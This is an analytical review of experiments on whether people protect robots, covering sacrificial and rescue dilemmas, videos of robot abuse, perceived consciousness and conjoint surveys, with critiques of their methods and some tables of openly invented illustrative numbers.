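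The results may not carry over to robots, because people gave the aliens an average consciousness rating of 76. But the method could be used to test the effects of body plan and whether a robot is switched on together. One chain could start with ten active humanoids against ten inactive ones, and another with ten inactive humanoids against ten inactive boxes. Participants would also rate whether each robot is conscious now and whether it could ever be.

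The experimenter would need both ratings to interpret the rescue choices. Few people would leave a sleeping person in a fire, since she could wake up and has a life to lose. If people think of an inactive humanoid in the same way, they might rate it as much less conscious now than an active one but save it just as often.

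## Whom to save: choosing between robots and people

The choice in Mazor and colleagues' imaginary fire was between groups of aliens, so saving one group never meant letting people die. Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) put human lives on one side of the choice in *Saving the robot or the human?* They used a sacrificial dilemma, a story in which someone can save several individuals by harming one.

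### One robot or several injured people

In the story, a group of people are injured, and the participant decides whether to put one individual at risk to save them. According to LMU's press release *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), that individual was a human, a robot that looked human-like or a robot that was clearly a machine.

In the first of two experiments, participants also read a story about the individual that was either neutral or gave it human attributes. LMU mentions stories in which the robot was compassionate, or had perceptions, experiences and thoughts of its own.

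*Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, reports that people were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans. They were less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or if they had read the humanising story.

The second experiment split the humanising story in two, so that some people read that the robot could act on its own initiative (agency) and others read that it had feelings. People were more inclined to spare the robot after reading about its feelings than after reading about its agency. Gray and colleagues' survey had shown a similar pattern, but only as a correlation. Nijssen and colleagues changed what people read and found that their choices changed too.

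Neither LMU nor *Caring About Robots* gives the number of participants or the share who refused to sacrifice each individual, so their accounts show the direction of the effects but not their size.

### What the picture did and what the story did

Comparing the human-looking robot with the plain machine, when both come with the neutral story, would show the effect of looks alone. Comparing the same robot with and without the humanising story would show the effect of the story alone. LMU combines the two effects when it reports that people were less likely to sacrifice a robot "the more the robot was humanized".

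The strongest claims in the coverage are about the effect of what participants read about the robot, rather than its appearance. LMU's statement that many participants would rather sacrifice the injured people applies to those who had read about the robot's emotional qualities. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a press release from Radboud University, likewise reports that people were less likely to sacrifice a robot presented as a conscious being with thoughts, pain and emotions. It then quotes Nijssen's warning about what a "human-looking robot" can make people feel and do, although the result just before the quote is about what people read. *Caring About Robots* reports that the robot's looks also had an effect.

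Unlike a picture, a story can state outright that a robot feels pain, and participants may accept this for the sake of the exercise, as they may have accepted that Gray and Wegner's supercomputer felt hunger. A story also makes the robot a particular individual with a history, while the injured people stay anonymous. Some participants may have protected the robot because it was the only character they knew anything about. Researchers could check this by giving the injured people stories too.

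A later study with a similar design, *Sacrificing the One for the Many* (2020), found that humanising the story made no significant difference. Participants saw a picture of a human, a dog or a human-looking robot, read a neutral or humanising description, and faced two dilemmas. The conference presentation's abstract doesn't give a sample size, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

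Participants were more likely to sacrifice the robot than the human, but they spared the dog about as often as the human. The presentation concludes that people were distinguishing living things from non-living things, not humans from everything else. The study's only robot looked human, so we can't tell whether participants would have sacrificed a plain machine more often. But they spared the dog more often than the robot, even though a dog looks much less like a person. In these choices, looking human seems to matter less than being alive, if it matters at all.

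### Did people put robots before humans?

The Outline wrote that the more robots looked and acted like humans, the more willing people were to sacrifice unknown humans to save the robots. This is partly true, because anyone who refuses to sacrifice the robot leaves the injured people without help. But someone can refuse without valuing the robot more than the people.

In a well-known version of the dilemma with a human victim, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by pushing a large man in front of it. Most people say they wouldn't push him, but this doesn't show that they value one life more than five. They may think it is wrong to use a person in this way, however many others it would save. Someone could apply the same rule to a robot while thinking that it matters much less than any of the injured people.

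| Individual at risk (invented numbers) | Refuse to sacrifice it | Agree to sacrifice it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 30% |
| Human-looking robot, story about feelings | 40% | 60% |
| Human-looking robot, neutral story | 25% | 75% |
| Plain machine, neutral story | 15% | 85% |

In these results, most people would sacrifice a robot with feelings, and they would do so twice as readily as they would sacrifice a human. Many people would still let humans die to spare the robot. Nijssen and colleagues also found that people protected humans more than robots, a comparison that the popular summary leaves out.

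Paulus concludes more modestly that participants attributed "a certain moral status" to the robot. This is reasonable, since few people would hesitate to break a toaster to save a group of injured strangers. But people can hesitate to sacrifice a robot for other reasons, and a sacrificial dilemma can't show which reasons they had.

### Sacrifice and rescue

In a rescue dilemma, someone can save only one of two parties. Suppose a robot and a stranger are in different rooms of a burning building, and a firefighter has time to reach only one. The firefighter doesn't have to harm anyone, and both would be lost if the firefighter did nothing. People who said to save the robot would be putting it before the stranger.

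In a sacrificial dilemma, the robot is safe if the participant does nothing. People who value the robot will spare it, but so will people who dislike causing harm, don't want to be responsible for the outcome or don't trust the plan to work. How the harm comes about also matters. *Caring About Robots* notes that most people would pull a lever to divert the trolley towards one person, but far fewer would push someone in front of it. Participants might therefore spare a robot more often if they had to push it than if they could send the same robot into danger by remote control.

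Researchers could measure participants' reluctance to act by reversing the story, so that the robot will be destroyed unless the participant diverts the danger towards the people. Suppose 40% of participants spare the robot when that means doing nothing, but only 3% divert the danger to save it. Most of the 40% would then have been avoiding an action rather than choosing the robot over the people.

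Caviola et al. (2020) used sacrificial dilemmas to study when people would harm a few animals, or a few humans, for the sake of a larger number. A similar test for robots would be to ask people whether they would sacrifice one robot to save five identical ones. Since each robot would be worth the same, anyone who refused would seem to be following a rule against harming robots. If nearly everyone agreed to the sacrifice, such a rule would probably not be why some people spare a robot at the expense of humans.

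### Reasons to spare a robot that isn't conscious

Some people may spare a robot because it seems expensive or useful. A humanoid with realistic skin looks more expensive than a box on wheels, and participants may be reluctant to destroy somebody else's valuable property. They may also think that a robot with hands could help the injured people. Telling all participants that the robots cost the same and can do the same things would remove most of this difference.

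Others may dislike the thought of damaging anything with a human shape. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) describes people who felt uncomfortable watching someone mistreat a two-legged or humanoid robot, but objected to the attacker's character rather than to a violation of the robot's rights. Researchers could test for this discomfort by including a shop mannequin and a crate of the same value in a dilemma. If people were more reluctant to sacrifice the mannequin than the crate, perceived consciousness would be an unlikely explanation.

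People can also be reluctant to harm a machine that they doubt can suffer. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 people in the US played a three-round game with the language model GPT-4o. In each round, they could harm the model for a small payment or leave it alone. It vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. Participants were generally sceptical that AI systems can suffer, yet they gave up the money slightly more often than they took it, harming the model in an average of 1.4 of the three rounds.

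GPT-4o had no body in this game, so its appearance can't explain the result. Participants may have found the simulated suffering unpleasant to read or felt that causing it reflected badly on them. Refusing to cause it also meant giving up only a small bonus, so people with the same reluctance might overcome it at once if human lives were at stake.

People would be more willing to sacrifice a robot if they assumed it was backed up or switched off. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, asks whether a robot is "dead" if its body is destroyed but all its data are stored online. A participant who assumes there is a backup might think the robot conscious and still sacrifice it without much regret. Dilemmas should therefore specify whether anyone can restore the robot and whether it is switched on.

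Whose life is in danger may also affect whether looking human helps or harms a robot. Nijssen said in IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?* that adults are more inclined to save a robot that looks human, but that its human appearance made them distrust it when their own lives needed saving.

### Does perceived consciousness explain the effect of looks?

One explanation of Nijssen and colleagues' results is that looking human makes a robot seem more conscious, so people protect it. This is a claim of mediation (one thing affecting another through a third), like Gray and Wegner's claim about Kaspar's face and unease.

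Suppose participants see either a humanoid or a box on wheels, rate how conscious it is from 0 to 100, and say whether they would sacrifice it. The humanoid's average rating is 20 and the box's is 12. Thirty percent refuse to sacrifice the humanoid, compared with 22% for the box. Among people who saw the same robot, the refusal rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional point of perceived consciousness.

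The humanoid's looks added eight points of perceived consciousness, so by the usual calculation, perceived consciousness accounts for 8 × 0.5 = 4 percentage points of refusals, called the indirect effect. The other four percentage points are the direct effect, which covers every other way looks might matter. Researchers would report that perceived consciousness explains half of the difference in refusals between the robots.

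But the same results could occur even if perceived consciousness had no influence on anyone's choice. Suppose half the participants are fond of robots. Their fondness could make them rate any robot as more conscious and, separately, make them less willing to sacrifice one.

| Participants (invented numbers) | Consciousness, box | Consciousness, humanoid | Refuse, box | Refuse, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
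| Not fond of robots | 4 | 12 | 18% | 26% |
| Fond of robots | 20 | 28 | 26% | 34% |
| Everyone | 12 | 20 | 22% | 30% |

The fond participants rate each robot's consciousness 16 points higher and refuse eight percentage points more often. That is again 0.5 percentage points per point of perceived consciousness, so the calculation produces the same result as before: half of the effect is due to perceived consciousness. In this example, though, the humanoid gets extra protection only because people dislike harming a human shape.

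Randomly assigning people to the robots makes the two groups similar, so researchers can be confident that looks changed both the ratings and the choices. It doesn't show whether the ratings affected the choices, because participants formed their own opinions about whether the robot was conscious, and people with different opinions may also differ in other ways.

People's choices could also affect their ratings of the robot's consciousness. Someone who has just agreed to destroy a robot has a motive to decide that it felt nothing. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with robots in radioactive mines suggests that people do adjust their views of robots' minds in this way. Asking for the rating first would avoid this, but it would also prompt people to think about consciousness just before they choose.

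A better test is to change perceived consciousness directly, as Nijssen and colleagues' stories probably did. Their results are good evidence that people will protect a robot more if they read that it has feelings, but weaker evidence that the robot's picture affected choices by making it seem more conscious. A story can attribute rich emotions to a robot, whereas even a humanoid usually gets a very low rating for experience. A strong belief that a robot has feelings might affect people's choices even if a change of a few points in that rating has almost no effect.

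Researchers could instead try to remove any difference in perceived consciousness. They would show some people a humanoid and others a plain machine, give everyone a convincing explanation of why neither can feel anything, and check that participants believed it. If people still spared the humanoid more often, its looks must affect choices in some other way. If the difference disappeared, we would have good reason to think that perceived consciousness had caused it.

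### What the alien experiments add

Mazor and colleagues ran three experiments, with 652 participants in total, to test whether perceived consciousness was linked to rescue choices. They used imaginary aliens partly so that people's existing opinions about particular AI systems wouldn't influence their answers. In the first experiment, each choice changed the size of one group by one, so we can work out from the final sizes how many of the 50 participants saved each species.

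| Feature of one species in the pair | Extra perceived consciousness (points out of 100) | Participants who saved that species |
|---|---|---|
| Sees finer differences and learns from delayed treats | 10.1 | 36 of 50 |
| Plans for the future | 10.9 | 34 of 50 |
| Combines information across the senses and both eyes | 8.9 | 34 of 50 |
| Has blood and DNA like ours | 9.9 | 34 of 50 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror and hides when caught stealing | 17.2 | 29 of 50 |

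If people had cared only about saving the larger group, the procedure would have produced a 25–25 split. Mazor and colleagues consider chains of ten people too short for the numbers to stabilize, so the counts don't show how many aliens of one species people think are worth ten of another.

Self-recognition, in the last row, raised perceived consciousness the most of these five features but increased rescues the least. The correlation between a feature's effect on perceived consciousness and its effect on rescues was 0.48 with self-recognition included (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.89) and 0.97 without it. Dropping the one exception makes the correlation look stronger than it should, and Mazor and colleagues hadn't preregistered this experiment.

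Participants also chose whom to save before they rated consciousness, so some may have given ratings that justified their choices. Mazor and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't designed the first experiment to test whether one caused the other. In their next two experiments, they split features such as self-recognition into separate observations and tested more people. From all three experiments, they conclude that beliefs about consciousness contribute to moral status, and that these beliefs partly explain why people favour aliens that are biologically similar to us.

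Across the experiments, signs of visual awareness contributed more to moral status than signs of self-awareness, although both had similar effects on perceived consciousness. How conscious people rate a being therefore can't be all that determines whether they save it. People may call an alien that recognises itself more conscious because it seems clever, and cleverness may earn it less protection than a capacity to feel. Similarly, agency protected Nijssen and colleagues' robots less than feelings did. But this explanation is incomplete, because sharp eyesight isn't a feeling either.

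A humanoid robot resembles us on the outside but not biologically. In the first alien experiment, only biological similarity had a detectable effect on how conscious people thought the aliens were and which ones they rescued. Together with the protection people gave to dogs, this suggests that a robot may gain little from a human shape if people know it is a machine. The evidence is indirect, since all the aliens were alive and their appearances differed much less than those of a humanoid robot and a box-shaped one.

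### Dilemmas in which the robot isn't the victim

Many studies of robots and moral dilemmas measure how people judge a robot's decisions, not whether they would save it. Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate what human and artificial agents did in dilemmas with and without lives at stake. *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, 2021) varied how uncanny the robot making the decision looked. Someone could distrust an android's decisions and still save it from a fire, so we can't infer rescue choices from these results.

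*When I Choose for You*, a small Italian study by Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska from December 2025, is preparation for a different kind of research. Participants sat beside a research assistant who faced 42 dilemmas and asked them, "What should I do?" One dilemma was whether to tell a dying patient the truth. Participants picked either the answer that followed a moral rule or the one with the better consequences.

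In the preliminary data, 20 people followed rules more often in dilemmas about personal relationships (p = 0.037) and took longer over dilemmas about life and death (p = 0.028) than in dilemmas that set truth against compassion. Each analysis compared six categories with the truth-and-compassion category, so a p-value slightly below 0.05 is weak evidence. The experiment didn't include a robot, but the team plans to repeat it with one in the assistant's place and expects people to base their choices more on consequences. Even that version would measure how people choose on a robot's behalf, not whether its looks make them want to save it.

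### The legal objection to saving the robot

Mamak, who works in criminal law, argues that sparing a robot at a person's expense could be a crime. Current legal systems put human life above everything else they protect, and they treat robots as property. A person who could save a human but fails to do so can be criminally liable. If a robot's human-like looks make someone hesitate to sacrifice it, the hesitation could endanger the people who need help, and the person who hesitated could be prosecuted.

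How often this would apply depends on the country. English law, for example, generally doesn't require bystanders to rescue strangers, though parents, lifeguards and others with a special responsibility may have to. The objection also relies on studies of hypothetical cases, like that of Nijssen and colleagues, and someone who hesitates over a story may act differently when faced with injured people.

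Mamak doesn't think moral philosophy gives humans priority in every possible case. If moral status depends on properties such as intelligence or sentience, a robot with the mind of an insect should come after a human, but a robot with a mind like ours might deserve equal treatment, and one that surpassed us in those properties might even come first. Kant, by contrast, thought we should treat animals well to preserve our own humanity, not because we owe them anything directly. If the same is true of robots, humans come first.

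Mamak therefore considers changes to robot design, such as requiring manufacturers to mark robots so that people can tell them from humans in an emergency, like a traffic accident in which a driver has seconds to choose what to hit. A mark would help a driver who might otherwise mistake a robot for a pedestrian. It might also make the robot seem less conscious, as the label "robot" did for the woman in De Freitas and colleagues' photograph. But the participants who refused to sacrifice the robots in Nijssen and colleagues' study had already read that these were robots, so they would have learned nothing new from a mark.

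## Mistreatment on video: a spider, a two-legged robot and a humanoid

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone harms a robot to save injured people. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied harm without such a reason in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*. They showed each of 201 adults one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of people abusing a robot. The robot was either a six-legged machine resembling a spider, a two-legged robot, or a humanoid made by Unitree.

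While participants watched, software used their webcams to check for angry expressions. Afterwards, they rated how human and eerie the robot seemed and how angry and guilty they had felt, and answered open questions.

Yang and colleagues measured how people reacted to the abuse, but didn't ask them to rate how conscious the robot was or how much it could feel. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more humanlike body made a robot seem more conscious.

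### One experiment in two papers

*Whether We Care, How We Reason*, by four of the same five researchers, also describes 201 people watching these videos. The participants are almost certainly the same, since both papers report an average age of 43.60 with a standard deviation of 11.86, 107 men and 93 women, and the same average humanness rating for each robot. Some of the written answers also match word for word.

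Yet the 2026 paper cites the 2025 one as earlier evidence that people are more protective of human-like robots. A reader who counted them as two experiments would wrongly think a second sample had confirmed the finding.

### Humanness, anger and guilt

| Average | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanness rating | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger rating | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
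| Guilt rating | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions per person | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Even the humanoid didn't seem very human. Its humanness rating was 2.76, which is below the midpoint of either a 1-to-5 or a 1-to-7 scale, though neither paper gives the scale's end points. The rating also wasn't significantly higher than the two-legged robot's (p = 0.20). So the experiment effectively compares a spider robot that seemed very unlike a human with two robots that seemed slightly more human.

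People were angrier after watching the two-legged robot or the humanoid being mistreated than after watching the spider, by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect. The result for guilt is less clear. Yang and colleagues write that both robots made people feel significantly guiltier than the spider did, but their comparisons show this only for the two-legged robot. For the humanoid, the difference was 0.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 1.04, which includes zero.

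The two-legged robot got the highest ratings for eeriness and for sending tingles down the spine. Yang and colleagues see this as an uncanny valley, and conclude that eeriness doesn't reduce people's concern for a robot. But the uncanny valley is about robots that look almost human, and none of these did. The two-legged robot was rated significantly higher than the humanoid for spine-tingling, but not for eeriness. Participants gave these ratings after watching the abuse, so they may have been reacting partly to the people in the video.

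The facial expressions are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The averages imply only about 32 brief angry expressions among the 201 people, about 27 of them during the two-legged robot's video. Some people must have made several, because the standard deviation (0.89) is much larger than the overall average (0.16). The figures would be nearly the same if six people had made about five each and nobody else had made any.

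Yang and colleagues suggest that people had to think harder about the abuse when the robot seemed neither human nor plainly a machine, and that this effort showed in their faces. But the result may depend on a few participants. It also doesn't match what participants reported, since those who saw the humanoid said they were just as angry.

### Angry at the abuser, unconvinced about the robot

In many of the written answers, participants condemned the people in the video but denied that the robot had feelings. One participant called the treatment cruel, "although it is still a machine, without feelings". Others thought that someone who bullies a robot would probably treat people badly too, or that hurting anything that can't fight back is a moral failing. Some who watched the spider lose its legs were embarrassed by their sympathy and called it irrational.

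These participants said the abuse was wrong because of what it showed about the abuser's character or what the abuser might do next. Kant gave a similar reason for treating animals well. The participants were not treating the robot as a moral patient, so anger at the abuse of a robot is poor evidence that the angry person thinks the robot is conscious.

Neither paper reports how many people combined these two views. Some may also have admitted that they felt sorry for the robot and then denied that it had feelings because they didn't want to sound foolish.

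A study with numerical ratings found the same combination. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 429 and 677 people, that used written stories about a social robot called George. Half the participants read that George could detect and show emotions, and half read that it couldn't. In some stories, a man called Dr Richardson looked after George, and in others he deliberately harmed it. The harm in the first experiment was stabbing a scalpel into George's sensors.

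In the second experiment, people who read about harm to the version of George without emotional abilities gave its capacity for pain an average rating of 1.57, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagreed that it could feel pain) to 7 (strongly agreed). Participants still disapproved of what Dr Richardson did. Across both versions of George, they rated the harm at 2.72 on average, on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), and George's emotional abilities made no significant difference to this rating. Dr Richardson had built the robot himself in this story, so people weren't just objecting to damage to somebody else's property.

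### Differences in moral outlook

*Whether We Care, How We Reason* compares participants with different moral outlooks. A questionnaire measured how much weight they gave to preventing harm and being fair, and how much to loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers subtracted the second score from the first, called the result "progressivism", and split the participants into a high group of 100 and a low group of 101.

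The high group was more willing to be physically close to the robot, for example by standing next to it (5.97 against 5.46). But the researchers found no evidence that the robot's form mattered more to one group than to the other.

The written answers suggest that the groups reasoned differently. Among people who saw the spider, the low group tended to dismiss the question, saying the robot was only a machine. The high group more often explained why morality didn't apply, and sometimes admitted feeling hurt anyway. Most people in both groups thought property law was enough to protect robots.

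About 40% of people in the low group who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid supported some form of legal protection. Many in the high group said laws would make sense if robots became sentient or joined families at home. They seem to have thought a robot's consciousness mattered more to its legal rights than to whether abusing it was wrong.

The paper concludes that a robot's human likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, and that their moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. These conclusions reasonably describe the quoted answers, but the paper gives a percentage for only one of the groups. Dividing people at the middle score also puts some with almost identical outlooks into different groups.

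### Was it the body or the video?

The videos differed in much more than the robot, which is a serious problem for concluding that body plan affected anger. Yang and colleagues took the videos from the internet. The comparison below combines the two papers' descriptions of them.

| | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Tore off its legs one by one | Kicked and pushed it | Hit, kicked and shoved it |
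| How they behaved | No mockery mentioned | Laughed at it | Laughed at it and taunted it |
| What happened to the robot | Lost its legs | Fell repeatedly | Stumbled and fell |

The spider video made people least angry even though the spider was the most permanently damaged, so the severity of the abuse can't easily explain their reactions, but mockery could. The other two videos show people laughing at a robot that struggles to stay upright, and viewers described these scenes as bullying. In the spider video, someone methodically takes the robot apart, and several viewers assumed this was a test of whether it could still walk. Viewers might have been just as calm if a researcher had removed a humanoid's arms to test its balance.

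The videos also differ in movement. A robot that falls may look as if it is trying to get away or recover, whatever its shape. The papers give little detail about the settings, but separate online clips usually differ in location, sound and camera work too.

The 2025 paper describes the humanoid inconsistently. It calls the robot "fully humanoid" in one place and "four-legged" and "animal-like" in others, and attributes viewers' comparisons with animals to its animal-like form. The 2026 paper identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which is a humanoid, and one viewer wrote that it resembled a human. A simpler explanation for the animal comparisons is that one question asked all the viewers how they would have reacted if the victim had been an animal.

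A better experiment would use computer animation to show the same person pushing a spider, two-legged or humanoid robot with the same pole in the same room, either laughing or taking notes. If laughter raised anger equally for all three robots and their shape made no difference, the bullying would explain the original result.

### A robot dog and a humanoid

Kuster et al. chose more comparable robots. Both came from Boston Dynamics and looked mechanical, but Atlas is a humanoid and Spot resembles a dog. The company had published videos of staff kicking Spot and hitting Atlas with a hockey stick, and many viewers had objected. Each participant watched either Atlas or Spot, which was either demonstrating its abilities or being treated this way. Another group watched a Roomba that nobody mistreated.

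On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Spot's consciousness at 3.45 and Atlas's at 2.72, although Atlas looked more human. They also gave Spot higher ratings for agency (3.76 versus 3.09) and experience (2.06 versus 1.57). But they rated Atlas as more deserving of compassion and protection when mistreated.

Kuster et al. conclude that people may care about a robot without thinking it is conscious. They describe Atlas as seeming less conscious than Spot but more worthy of protection. But these differences come from different videos. Spot seemed more conscious than Atlas only in videos where nobody harmed the robots, and in one of those Spot opened a door, which may have impressed people. Among people who saw a robot mistreated, the two seemed about equally conscious (p = 0.85), but viewers felt more compassionate and protective toward Atlas (p = 0.006).

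This result is more modest, but it still suggests that something other than perceived consciousness influenced people's concern. That could be a human shape, but the videos also differed in the tasks the robots were doing, the way people hit them, and length (46 seconds to 2 minutes 41 seconds). The published statistics imply only about 32 people per video. People also thought it slightly more wrong to harm Atlas than Spot (p = 0.048), but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for participants' gender (p = 0.06).

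Perceived mind and moral standing are somewhat related. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks had 422 people watch a video of the humanoid Ray introducing itself. Those who agreed more that Ray had a mind also tended to agree more that it could feel pain, was capable of morality and was trustworthy. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.51, so one rating accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in another. Many people could therefore see little mind in a robot and still object to its mistreatment.

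### Three robots with the same voice

When people imagine the mistreatment themselves, the robot's shape seems to make little difference. In *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, Banks analysed 1,395 stories by 465 people about how humans might treat robots well or badly. Banks found 36 forms of moral concern in the stories, and most were about equally common whether the writer had seen a human-shaped, animal-shaped or machine-shaped robot.

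The stories came from an earlier survey by Banks, *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021). Each participant watched one robot introduce itself. The human-shaped robot was a RoboThespian with a face projected onto its head, the animal-shaped one was a six-legged, spider-like machine, and the machine-shaped one was a stationary device with a single eye. All three used the same script and recorded voice, so they differed only in what people could see. Participants then wrote about three areas of morality, such as care, fairness or liberty.

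Two forms of concern did vary. People who saw the spider were the most likely to write about giving up resources to a robot. Banks suggests they may have wanted to keep their distance from it. People who saw the human-shaped robot were the most likely to write about designing robots to be free. But 36 comparisons at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce about two significant results by chance, unless the analysis corrected for this.

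Banks's survey separates robots' looks from their other differences much better than the abuse videos do. But it is less sensitive to how strongly people feel, because someone asked to write about cruelty to robots can do so without caring about them. A story about smashing a one-eyed box counts as much as one about smashing a humanoid, even if the writer would find the second much more upsetting. The survey also collected only about 39 stories on average for each combination of robot and topic, and Banks hadn't designed it to compare robots.

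The two sets of results are compatible if a robot's shape affects how upset people are by abuse but not what kinds of abuse they can imagine. They are also compatible if shape has little effect on either and if the mockery in two of Yang and colleagues' videos made people angry.

### Harm can make a robot seem more able to feel

All of Yang and colleagues' participants saw someone abuse a robot, and the abuse itself could have changed how much of a mind they saw in it. Ward and colleagues reported in 2013 that reading about deliberate harm led people to see more of a mind in the robot George, as it did with the patient whose food supply a nurse unplugged. People also thought George more capable of pain if they read that Dr Richardson stabbed it than if they read that he oiled its circuits.

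The proposed explanation is that people think a moral act involves someone who acts and someone who benefits or suffers. When they read about deliberate cruelty, they look for a victim who can suffer, and the robot is the only candidate. Ward and colleagues found the opposite when the victim was a fully conscious human. People attributed less of a mind to that victim after deliberate harm, and the researchers suspected that this was dehumanisation.

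In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) tested the effect with pictures instead of stories. Each of 253 people saw a computer-generated face, either human or robotic, with or without a burn on one side. A hand pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. Participants rated the character's capacity for feelings, desires, personality and consciousness.

| Average mind rating, 1–7 | With burn | Without burn |
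|---|---|---|
| Robot, taser | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| Robot, flower | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Human, taser | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Human, flower | 5.37 | 4.05 |

Overall, the burn significantly raised perceived mind (p = 0.01), and whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no significant difference. Küster and Swiderska conclude that visible harm raised perceived mind for both kinds of character, but most of the increase came from the human face with the flower. For the robot, the burn added only about 0.22 points on average, slightly less than one standard error if the groups were of similar size. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the effect on robots alone.

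The burn also changed the robot's appearance. Küster and Swiderska gave the robotic and human faces the same underlying skin texture, and a burn may make a surface look more like living flesh. If so, people could have seen more of a mind in the burned robot without thinking of it as a victim.

Kuster et al. expected mistreatment to raise perceived mind in their Boston Dynamics videos, but it didn't. Spot even seemed less conscious when people mistreated it than when it was demonstrating its abilities. However, the videos differed in more than harm, because the unharmed Spot had more opportunity to look clever.

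The story that Ward and colleagues used in 2013 gave George "surprising emotional capabilities". Wieringa and colleagues added a version of George without them to test whether these capabilities explained why the 2013 effect was so large. Harm raised perceived pain in both experiments, but the effect was smaller than in 2013, and they found no good evidence that it depended on George's emotional capabilities. In the second experiment, harm increased the pain rating from 2.14 to 2.73 for the emotional robot and from 1.34 to 1.57 for the version without emotional capabilities.

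However, harm didn't raise perceived mind in general. Wieringa and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. In the second experiment, harm raised perceived pain by about 0.4 points, and each extra point of perceived pain went with about half a point more perceived mind, so harm should have raised perceived mind by 0.20 points through perceived pain. The actual change was −0.01, and they attribute the 0.21-point difference to a direct effect of harm that lowered perceived mind. The first experiment gave a similar result, with an increase of 0.13 points through perceived pain and a direct decrease of 0.18.

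Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people first react to George as a victim and then deny that it has a mind, perhaps to justify the harm or to feel less uneasy. De Freitas and colleagues' participants may have done something similar after reading about robots in radioactive mines.

But the same numbers could arise even if nobody denied the victim any mental capacity. A story about a deliberate attack makes people think about pain, so they might raise their pain rating and leave the others unchanged. People who give high ratings for pain generally give high ratings for other mental capacities too, so the analysis would predict a rise in those as well. If they didn't rise, the estimated effect of harm would be negative.

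Testing a different kind of harm could help to separate these explanations. In one version of the story, Dr Richardson would deliberately erase George's memories instead of attacking its body. This would still be cruel, but it would give readers less reason to think about pain in particular. In the other version, he would carefully back up the memories. If readers of the first version rated George's mind lower, but both groups gave the same rating for pain, that would be better evidence that people deny a robot's mind when they see someone harm it.

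## How much looks count against behaviour, description and physical presence

The spider, the two-legged robot and the humanoid in Yang and colleagues' experiment appeared in different videos, so nobody can tell how much of the viewers' anger was due to the robots' bodies. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing robots in words and varying each feature independently. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* did this with 11 features at once, including the body, the expression of emotion and the use of moral judgement.

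The researchers showed 1,163 US residents pairs of "artificial beings" and asked which of the two it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each being was a column in a table, and each row gave one feature, usually as "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent". For the body, the options were no physical body, a robot-like one or a human-like one. Each person made 13 choices, so the study collected evaluations of 30,238 beings in total. To keep the tables short, the researchers showed each person only seven of the 11 features, picked at random.

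Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. A computer picks the level of every feature at random, so beings with a human-like body are on average no more emotional, cooperative or intelligent than beings without a body. If people still choose them more often, the body must be the reason.

People chose beings with a human-like body 15.9 percentage points more often than beings with no body, and beings with a robot-like body 6.6 points more often. We can convert these differences into approximate shares. People picked one being from every pair, and the three types of body came up about equally often, so the three shares must average about 50%. If *x* is the share for beings with no body, then *x* + (*x* + 6.6) + (*x* + 15.9) = 150, so *x* is about 42.5%. The same calculation works for the other features with three levels.

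| Feature | Chosen at lowest level | Chosen at middle level | Chosen at highest level | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 38.3% | 49.6% | 62.0% | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | 39.3% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | 40.2% | 51.1% | 58.6% | 18.4 |
| Cooperation | 40.8% | 50.7% | 58.4% | 17.6 |
| Body (none, robot-like, human-like) | 42.5% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 15.9 |
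| Autonomy | 44.4% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 10.6 |

Going from no body to a human-like one therefore had about two-thirds as much effect as going from no moral judgement to a great deal of it. But the ranking depends on which levels the researchers compare. Expressing emotions "somewhat" added only 10.1 points, less than a human-like body. The gap between a robot-like body and a human-like one, the comparison closest to a box and a humanoid in a corridor, was 9.3 points.

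### A body in words

Participants read the phrase "human-like physical body" but weren't shown a body. Some may have imagined a perfect replica of a person and others a plastic robot with arms. "Robot-like" is just as vague, since many people picture a typical robot with a head and two legs. Some beings with no body may also have seemed unusually human, because the instructions said that artificial beings could include virtual copies of human brains.

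A table also changes how much attention the body gets. In a photograph, people see a robot's body at once and have to guess how it behaves. The table listed the body as one row out of seven, and people could weigh it against the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much people think a body should count when they compare machines deliberately, but weaker evidence of how much seeing a body affects them.

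The percentages also don't measure how wrong people thought the harm was. Someone who thought it was fine to harm any machine still had to pick one from each pair. The question was about harm, so the results aren't direct evidence of whether a human-like body made a being seem more conscious.

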